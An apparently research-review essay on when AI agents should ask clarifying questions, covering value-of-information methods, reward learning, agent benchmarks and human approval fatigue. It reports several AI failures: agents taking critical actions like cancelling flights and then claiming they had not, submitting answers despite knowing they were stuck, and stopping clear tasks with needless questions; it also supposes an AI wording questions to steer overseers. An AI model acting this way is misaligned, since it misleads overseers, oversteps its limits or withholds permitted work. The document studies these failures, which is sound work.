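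In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a designer sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that would produce the best behaviour in a training environment. The system treats this choice as evidence about the true reward and selects each set to maximise the expected information gain about that reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the selection as greedy, meaning the system considers only the next question.

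In their 2010 work on recommendations, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier judged questions by the decisions they lead to. Their choice queries show a person several options and ask for a favourite. They proved that, if people choose accurately, the set whose favourite has the highest expected value is also the most valuable set to ask about. For the papers on the desk, the favourite has an expected value of 10 when the robot offers "throw away or file", 7.6 for "throw away or stack", and 4.4 for "file or stack". A truthful choice from any of these pairs would show which candidate is right, but the robot can simply do what the owner picked only if it offered the first pair.

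### Rules aimed at the reward and at the policy

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two aims in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward from demonstrations. For each query, the system gives a starting state, and someone who usually but not always picks good actions demonstrates from there. Their first rule, Reward-EIG, chooses the starting state whose demonstration has the highest expected information gain about the reward.

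PAC-EIG instead looks for mistakes in the system's current policy. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the policy's regret should be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state, the rule compares the policy's action with each alternative and classes it as correct, approximately correct or not correct. It then picks the demonstration expected to give the most information about these classifications. Once the system knows that an alternative is worse, learning how much worse adds nothing to the score. A version called νPAC-EIG also weights each possible mistake by how often the policy visits the state.

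PAC-EIG still measures information in bits, so it doesn't fully calculate the value of information. It treats a mistake whose loss is slightly above the permitted amount the same as one whose loss is a hundred times larger. ActiveVaR, which Brown, Cui and Niekum introduced in 2018, accounts for the size of the loss. It selects the starting state with the highest value at risk, a level that the policy's loss will exceed only with a small chosen probability, and queries the human there. But a large expected loss from one starting state may come from a bad choice much later, and ActiveVaR would then query the wrong state.

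The experiments used small grids with random rewards, and each experiment was repeated 16 times. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting states, where each answer was one action in one state, νPAC-EIG reached zero regret by the 50th question. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and PAC-EIG, which lacks the weighting, all did worse, at about the same level as each other, so the gain came from ignoring squares the agent would rarely visit. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, every square mattered, and Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and the rules aimed at the policy performed about equally well.

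A fourth grid-world rule failed completely. It selected squares for demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. One grid had a "jail" square that no action could leave, so all actions there were equally pointless and therefore equally likely, and the rule kept selecting the jail forever.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations that PAC-EIG needs, the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. The limit is far too loose to plan with. For 100 squares, four actions, ε and δ of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a demonstrator as accurate as the one on the larger grid, it exceeds a trillion demonstrations, while the experiment needed 50. The tests are also much simpler than most real tasks, though *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended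 the underlying method to agents that see only raw pixels, including in two Atari games.

### Looking one question ahead

All of these rules evaluate one question at a time. An agent with one-step lookahead compares acting now with asking one question and then acting. Because it ignores questions it might ask later, it can judge a useful first question to be worthless.

Suppose four candidates are equally likely. Each has its own action, which yields 10 if that candidate is right and −20 if it is wrong, and the null action yields 0. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining candidates in half. After one answer, two candidates remain, and acting on either has an expected value of −5, so the agent would still do nothing. One-step lookahead therefore gives the first question a value of zero, and the agent won't ask it at any positive price. But after two answers the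 agent would know the right candidate and gain 10, so the pair of questions is worth asking at any price below 5 each. Information gain handles this case better because each question provides one bit.

Unreliable answers can have the same effect. If the owner of the papers is right only 55% of the time, one answer of "rubbish" raises the probability of R1 from 70% to 74%, just short of the 75% at which the robot would throw the papers away. If the errors are independent, a second "rubbish" raises it to 78%. The two answers together are then worth about 0.3, although the first alone is worth nothing.

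If the agent's model of the person is right and the decision problem ends when the agent acts, one-step lookahead can err only by asking too little. An agent that plans further ahead can also ask one question and then act, so its best plan is at least as good as that one.

The computation needed grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With 20 possible questions and two answers to each, there are 40 combinations to consider one step ahead, 1,600 two steps ahead and 2.56 million four steps ahead. For each one, the agent has to update its beliefs and find the best action, which may itself be a hard planning problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable in their setting and say that existing approximate solvers can't handle open-ended language. They use one-step lookahead and acknowledge that it is short-sighted. A compromise that needs less computation than full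 planning is to score a few pairs of questions as if each pair were a single question, which would be enough to solve the example with four candidates.

### Acting first and being corrected later

People often correct a wrong answer without being asked, so an assistant can learn by acting as well as by asking. Most work on clarifying questions leaves this out because it assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. Suppose an assistant gives one reading of a request a probability of 70%, and answering a question or making a correction takes the user one unit of effort. Asking always takes one unit, while acting on the likelier reading takes 0.3 units on average, because the user has to correct it only 30% of the time. This comparison assumes that a mistake does no lasting harm. A correction would come too late if, for example, a robot had already shredded the papers.

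In their paper of September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into a method for language-model assistants called REVOIR. For an ambiguous request, a language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants (five in the question-answering tests) and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores become the hypotheses' probabilities. REVOIR then compares two numbers:

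value of acting = expected reward − cost of reading the reply + P(correction) × (expected reward after the correction − cost of writing it)

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of reading the question − cost of writing the answer

To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR generates five possible questions and simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give. After each simulated answer, it updates its probabilities and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise acts. If the user can't make corrections, the last term in the value of acting disappears.

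For question answering, the experimenters estimated the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the leading hypothesis. They penalized each message by its length. The penalty is 0 up to a word budget, then rises to 1, the reward for a perfect answer, at twice the budget. REVOIR therefore incurs no penalty for short questions, however many it asks.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user and another scored each final answer from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in conversations that ended with the assistant's answer.

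| Method | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Asking until confident | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary prompted reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Prompted reasoning, 20 attempts combined | 5.6 | 0.564 |

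REVOIR scored slightly higher than the information-gain version while asking far fewer questions at the largest budget. Combining 20 attempts gave the highest score, but needed up to two to four times as many tokens to overtake REVOIR. The differences are small, but there was little room for improvement, since even an assistant that could see the correct answer scored only 0.619. People agreed with the automatic judge in 41 of 57 cases, which is a reason not to rely on gaps of one or two hundredths.

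The evidence is clearer from tests in which simulated users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions in these tests, and its total of questions and corrections also fell, while every other method's total rose. REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections. At its best, the information-gain version scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. The method that asks until it is confident needed 12 and scored lower than REVOIR.

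More reasoning didn't produce the same judgement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ordinary prompting at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions at levels above "low". They think the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

The other test, ADAPT, put assistants in a simulated household with more than 230 objects and asked them to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask questions as they cooked. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. That was 13 to 15 percentage points more than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and REVOIR asked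 roughly a fifth as many questions.

REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 points. The penalty for each question was tiny (0.0005), so by Good's theorem extra answers should hardly hurt an agent that uses them well. REVOIR's lead must therefore come mostly from how it used what it knew. Without the examples, its scores fell to 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

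## What does asking cost in practice, and do agents ask at the right moment?

REVOIR's household test applied only a nominal penalty to each question. In practice, answering a question takes a person's time, interrupts what they were doing, and leaves them less attention for later questions. The agent also has to wait for the answer.

The 13.8 hours of comparisons under Park and Collins's best rule would cost about $410 at $30 an hour, or about $2,000 at a specialist's rate of $150 an hour. Both wages are only illustrative.

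The other costs depend on when the agent asks. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) collects queries in batches. After each training episode, the system ranks the agent's actions by how unsure it is that each was the best available, and several trainers label only the most uncertain ones. The system also estimates each trainer's reliability as the labels come in. The trainers were simulated, but real ones could label such a batch in one sitting without holding up a task.

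When an agent asks a question during a task, it must either stop and wait or keep working on a guess that it may have to undo. The person has to stop what they are doing to answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median is about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches last over 45 minutes. The person is probably still watching the screen after 45 seconds but has probably moved on to something else after 45 minutes.

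### Approval without reading

The best data on fatigue come from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks whether it may run a command. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

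Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click.

*Auto mode* also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, against 3% of permission prompts, so people apparently still read some questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Many permission prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. In 31 of the 105 cases,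 some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

In Anthropic's usage data, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic takes this as a sign of growing trust, and notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Approval logs can't show which explanation is right. This is a serious problem for a system that learns rewards from people's answers, because an approval given without thought is no evidence of what the person wants.

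### A mentor for the CoinRun agent

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent was trained on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it could ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with displaced coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that time step. The experimenters ran each method on 1,000 levels and measured how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help on a given share of time steps. They did not include a penalty for asking in the reward because the size of that penalty would vary so much between applications.

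Five of the methods measured how unsure the agent was about its next action:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the probability of the action it actually picked
- the raw score behind each of those two probabilities, which makes two more methods
- the entropy of its probabilities over all actions

Trinh and colleagues set a threshold by recording these values while the agent played its training levels. For example, the 20th percentile of the first measure is the value that the top action's probability fell below in 20% of training steps. In the new levels, the agent asked whenever the probability was below that value.

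With a threshold that 20% of training steps had crossed, the agent asked in very close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and thresholds set at other percentiles matched in the same way. This is a bad sign, because the agent would have asked more often if the displaced coin had made it less sure of its actions.

With each of the five methods, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and the methods did not differ significantly from one another. But an agent that asked at random moments did significantly better than all five for the same amount of help. In the recordings, the agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, and repeatedly, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended, which may explain why asking at random worked better.

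The experimenters next tried an anomaly detector, which scores how far an observation is from those seen in training. It barely improved on the five methods when applied to the raw images. It did clearly better with the agent's internal features, about as well as asking at random, but its requests were also unrelated to the appearance of the coin.

To see how much better asking could get, they also used the new levels to train two policies that decide when to ask, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method. The policy given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

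Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. If so, no threshold on those features could make it ask for the right reason. The five measures also track uncertainty about the best action for the goal the agent has learned, not about whether that goal is correct, so an agent that confidently runs right shows no such uncertainty as it passes the coin. A system that kept both "get the coin" and "move right" as candidate goals would find them in conflict at that point, provided it could represent the coin.

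Such a system would also get more from each answer, because one answer about which goal the designers meant would apply to every later level. The mentor's help covered only a single time step, and the agent learned nothing from it.

### Missed and needless questions

Language models can represent far more of what people might want than the CoinRun agent could, but they still often fail to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it, though the Claude models did so most often.

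An agent is sometimes right not to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people don't often ask about ambiguous language either, and that much of the ambiguity in the conversations it studied seemed to be deliberate, to save effort. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. A useful test of an agent therefore has to count needless questions as well as missed ones.

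In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people remove or obscure three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person for help. This was a language model that supplied a missing fact if the question was aimed at it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of missing facts the agent obtained, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant.

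| Model | Recall, database | Precision, database | Recall, programming | Precision, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These agents missed between 39% and 86% of the facts they needed, and between 43% and 74% of their questions were irrelevant. The models solved 67–91% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts at the start. When they had to ask, the best of them solved just under 40% of the database tasks and around a tenth of the programming tasks. The GPT models mostly failed to notice that anything was missing, while Claude often noticed. In 45% of the cases where Claude's work departed from what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck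 but submitted an answer anyway.

The precision figures may be somewhat too low, because the benchmark counts sensible questions as irrelevant if they aren't about the removed facts. Every task also had gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents interrupt clear tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this on 156 unambiguous tasks. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 17.3% of runs ended with a question and no work done.

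*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents act when they should and stop when they should. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. An agent passes the pair only if it acts on the first task and, on the second, refuses or asks before doing anything critical, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Across 17 models, agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

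Some agents stopped too late. Seven models that were told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions cancelled first and noticed the contradiction afterwards. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the critical action and then claimed it had not. Where the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign.

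The models also refused or asked about as often in tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file (63%) as in tasks that only called for a report (62%). An agent that weighed the value of information would ask more readily in tasks that involved actions, where mistakes tend to do more harm.

### Early or late in the task

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed one piece of information from the instructions, stopped the agent from asking, and supplied the missing piece after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts when the missing piece was the goal.

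| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. That is true of the tool-use tasks, where a wrong choice in the first few steps spoils the rest. In those tasks, supplying a missing data source stayed useful for longer, but it had stopped helping by 70% of the way through. In code repair, even a very late answer was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Each column rests on about 20 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences mean little.

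When agents were free to choose when to ask, they asked late or not at all. Three models each ran 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents waste more work when the answer comes late. In these tasks, the share of actions before the answer that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so this share is an upper limit on wasted work.

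However, an agent can't ask everything at the start, because most gaps show up only once the work has begun. On database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the task and ask questions. It therefore makes sense to settle the goal within the first few actions and ask about details as they come up.

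### What training changes

The same team trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of missing facts it had obtained. Training on 120 tasks raised its recall and precision on new tasks, and it solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something that wasn't specific to one kind of task.

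*CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports smaller gains from training a small model to ask on behalf of an agent in simulated customer service. The agent's success rate rose from 16.5% to 18.3% in retail and from 13.3% to 17.3% for an airline, and the interactions became cheaper.

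The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models ask more. GPT-5.4-mini asked few questions at high reasoning effort in the REVOIR tests. But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that reasoning models asked more than non-reasoning models, and that prompting non-reasoning models to reason step by step narrowed the gap.

In real use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says it trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that the model may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

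### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a question takes up two minutes of a developer's time, including the interruption, and a wrong guess takes 40 minutes to fix. If the agent's guess is wrong with probability p, asking avoids an average of 40p minutes of fixing, so the agent should ask whenever p is above 2/40, or 5%. If the developer reads questions so carelessly that only half of the answers prevent the mistake, the threshold doubles to 10%.

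Training rewards also set a threshold for asking, whether or not anyone intends it. With a reward of 0.3 for a relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for an irrelevant one, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The final reward in HiL-Bench lowers this threshold somewhat. For a threshold of 5%, the reward for a relevant question would have to be 19 times the penalty for an irrelevant one.

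The same costs can help in choosing between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of pairs in AgentAbstain, but their errors differed. Gemini failed to act on 9.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and failed to stop on 34.6% of the tasks where it should have stopped. Opus failed to act on 23.5% and failed to stop on 21.0%. The table assumes that one task in ten needs a question, that every failure to act is a needless question, and that every needed question gets a useful answer.

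| Policy | Minutes lost per task if a mistake costs 40 | Minutes lost per task if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.69 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Always ask | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Opus is the better choice if a mistake costs more than about 20 minutes, and Gemini if it costs less.

For a mistake that would take 40 hours to repair, the threshold falls below 0.1%, which in practice means always asking. This need not overburden people, because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. An agent that asked before each irreversible action would ask about once in 125 actions.

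All of this depends on the agent's estimate of p. The CoinRun agent would have estimated the chance that it should stop for the coin at close to zero, so no sensible threshold would have made it ask. Random queries, like the audits for errors that all candidates share, are one safeguard. In CoinRun, asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain.

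## How should the question be put so that a person can answer it?

A system can ask a person about the same uncertainty in several ways. Suppose a robot carrying a mug of coffee across a table has not yet learned how far to stay from a laptop. It could show the person one path or several, or ask in words whether the laptop matters.

| Format | What the person sees | What one answer reveals | Where it fails |
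|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One path, to mark good or bad | A verdict on that path, at most 1 bit | People need a cut-off for "good", which may drift |
| Choice between two trajectories | Two clips | Which is better, at most 1 bit | Gives no reason, and both may be bad |
| Choice between high-scoring states | One image that each candidate scores highly | Which of the candidates to keep | The images may look alike, or differ in irrelevant ways |
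| Selection or ranking | Several cases | Several bits | Takes longer, and people must keep all the cases in mind |
| Which feature matters | Names of features | Which features belong in the reward | Some preferences don't divide into features |
| Verbal description | Each candidate in words | Which candidate to keep, including for cases nobody has seen | The words may not match what the candidate rewards |

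*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates feedback on particular cases from feedback on features. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes both kinds among its six formats: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. Descriptive preferences resemble preferences between features.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections about a reward that is a weighted sum of features. A demonstration shows only that one path is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two paths. But this result concerns what each format could reveal in total. A single good demonstration may still rule out more candidate rewards than a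 single comparison, because it ranks one path against every alternative from that start.

### Picking from a set, or ranking it

In *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system learns which words people find positive and which they find negative. In a selection query, the person picks the most positive or most negative word in a set and then labels it. In a ranking query, the person puts all the words in order and marks where the positive ones end. With four words, a selection has eight possible answers, which is up to 3 bits. A ranking has 24 possible orders and five places for the mark, so there are 120 answers, or up to 6.9 bits. (The paper's own table gives about 4.3.)

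| Format | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but saves only 42% of the time, slightly less than selection saves. The response times are estimates from 83 crowd workers for selection and 63 for ranking. The numbers of answers come from simulated annotators based on ratings people gave earlier, so no real person has taught the system this way from start to finish.

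Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated the information gained per second. On that measure, the best query was a ranking of ten words, and the best size for a selection was three. These results depend on how fast people can take in the options. Someone can read ten words at a glance, but watching ten 10-second clips of a robot takes 100 seconds before the ranking begins.

The additional bits from a ranking are also useful only if there is that much left to learn about the reward. If two equally likely candidate rewards remain, even a perfectly reliable answer gives at most one bit about which is right, however many items the person ranks. Rankings are therefore better suited to estimating a reward's many weights than to choosing between two extrapolations.

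### Asking for the reason

A comparison shows that someone prefers one mushroom to another, but not whether the reason was its colour, shape or smell. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask people to say which mushroom is better on individual features and to describe which features mattered to their choice.

The system treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap the two mushrooms' values for that feature and assume the person's preference would stay the same. If the mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions two, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to swap the other four, so one answer becomes 16 training examples, including the original.

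In simulations, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the alternatives, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of query, found the same pattern. However, the experimenters gave the participants reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness, so the participants did not use their own tastes.

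Participants who compared individual features without describing what mattered took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Participants who compared features and also described what mattered did not differ significantly from the mushroom-only group in either respect. This is encouraging, but groups of 12 are too small to show that descriptions take no extra effort.

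The format assumes that a person's preference for something is the sum of their preferences for its features. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about the bounciness, colour or size of balls in general. A description may also be too ambiguous for the system to connect it to the right feature.

It is also risky to assume that people don't care about what they leave unmentioned. Someone comparing two robot paths may mention only the laptop because the mug stays upright in both. If the system concluded that tilting the mug never matters, it would learn to spill coffee. Peng and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which swaps only values found in the pair the person saw. Since the mug is upright in both paths, swapping its values changes nothing, and the system learns nothing about spills.

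### Telling the person what to look at

People also leave things out when they demonstrate a task. A teacher who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may pay little attention to the laptop, and the robot may mistake the resulting path for a preference. An earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, proposed naming the neglected feature and requesting more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths, so the person no longer has to perform the part of the task they had already struggled to show.

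The robot first infers which features its teacher neglected. If the mug's tilt hardly varies across demonstrations but its distance to the laptop varies widely, the teacher probably controlled the tilt and neglected the distance. A language model separately classifies some features as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

The robot then adjusts its beliefs about the weight of each feature in the reward:

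- For features the teacher attended to, it keeps its estimate and its level of confidence.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats all weights within the allowed range as equally plausible before the first answer.
- For irrelevant features, it pulls the weight towards zero, more strongly the more often the language model judged the feature irrelevant in ten attempts.

The usual method keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations, including accidental patterns, so the robot may use its first questions to correct a false inference that the person likes the mug near the laptop. After the adjustment, most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain will show paths that differ in those features.

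Before the person chooses, the robot also explains that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on that. It interprets their choice with a modified Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ β × w × (φ(A) − φ(B))))

The sum runs over the features, and φ and w are again a feature's value and weight. The new term, β, is how much attention the person is assumed to pay to that feature. With an explanation, β is zero for every feature the explanation doesn't name.

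Merker and colleagues tested the adjusted beliefs in two simulated scenes in which an arm carried a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. The score was the true reward of the 20 paths that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the possible range. The adjustment improved on the usual method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one combination, where the teacher neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

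The explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the teacher had neglected one feature, they helped at first, but performance then declined. Answers about the laptop alone give no information about how to trade distance from it against keeping the mug upright. As the weight on the laptop grew, the other weights also had to shrink because their total size was limited. Adding explanations to the usual method without adjusting its beliefs eventually made it perform worse in all four settings.

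The user study had 12 participants, with an average age of about 24. Each made 80 choices, 20 in each of the four combinations of usual or adjusted beliefs, with or without an explanation. In each combination, ten choices were about a task where the simulated teacher had neglected the laptop, and ten were about a task where it had neglected a nearby person.

The adjustment and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The standardised effect (the average improvement divided by how much it varied between participants) was 1.36 for the adjustment alone, 1.55 for the explanation alone and 5.84 for both.

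Explanations also made the questions easier to understand and answer. With adjusted beliefs, they reduced reported workload from 25.1 to 17.2 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked weighing the features without guidance.

These results come from favourable conditions. The experimenters told participants the four objectives in advance, and the robot always had the correct diagnosis. The study therefore shows that people can convey a goal they have been given, but it doesn't test whether the format would bring out a preference they had never put into words. In simulation, where the robot had to make its own diagnosis, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded useful information.

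The participants watched simulated paths because running arbitrary paths on a real robot arm would have been unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the danger, but also the bad behaviour that people need to see to reject it.

### Concepts that cannot be printed

The distance to a laptop is easy to name and to show, but a commenter on one of Armstrong's posts about concept extrapolation pointed out that the concepts that matter most may not be. When two complicated, abstract concepts in an advanced AI's world-model diverge, the AI ought to ask which one people meant, but its designers can't print out the concepts as they can print pictures from an image classifier. The AI could work out for itself how to ask, if it were motivated to learn what people meant. But the commenter also noted that the question would then no longer be an independent safeguard on that part of the AI's motivation.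 An AI with other aims could word the question to get the answer that served those aims.

One option is to show the person what each concept would lead the system to do. ACE did this in *CoinRun* with two images, and the choices between robot paths do it with clips. In the user study, the adjusted beliefs improved the learned reward even without an explanation, so showing well-chosen consequences can be enough. But in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, showing a single path did not help. The robot carried out its current policy in front of 12 people, who then gave new demonstrations. On average, its score changed by −0.016, about the same as with no guidance (−0.018). Participants had to work out what was wrong from one example, which is harder than choosing between two. Naming the neglected feature raised the score by 0.021, though part of that gain depended on giving the feature more weight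 when learning from the new demonstrations.

Showing a person the consequences of each candidate helps only if the person can see the difference. In Armstrong's example of the happy videos, the high-scoring states of both candidates could look like smiling faces. The person would need a wider view that included the screens, and the system would have to identify the screens as relevant. A short clip also helps little when the candidates differ only in what happens years later.

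A second reply is to describe the candidates in words. The robot's explanations helped people, but each was a fixed sentence with a name from the designers' list filled in. REVOIR's hypotheses about what a user wants don't come from such a list, but they are sentences from the start, so REVOIR never has to translate a concept from a network into words. If a system did, designers could test the description by asking people to use it to predict which of two new cases the candidate would score higher. If people were often wrong, the description would be misleading, or at least too vague to use.

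A third reply to the commenter's objection about concepts too abstract to picture draws on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts represent. The heat maps that people can use to choose between DivDis heads are a modest example. But a heat map can only show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. It would not distinguish two concepts that depend on the same part of an image, and a concept such as consent has no location to highlight, so heat maps don't answer the objection.

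### When the right answer is missing

A well-presented question can still lack an answer that matches what the person meant. Suppose a robot's two candidate rules are "stay away from the laptop" and "ignore the laptop", but the owner wants it to keep away only when the mug is full. Either choice would be partly wrong. The October study had this limitation because participants could click only "Prefer A" or "Prefer B".

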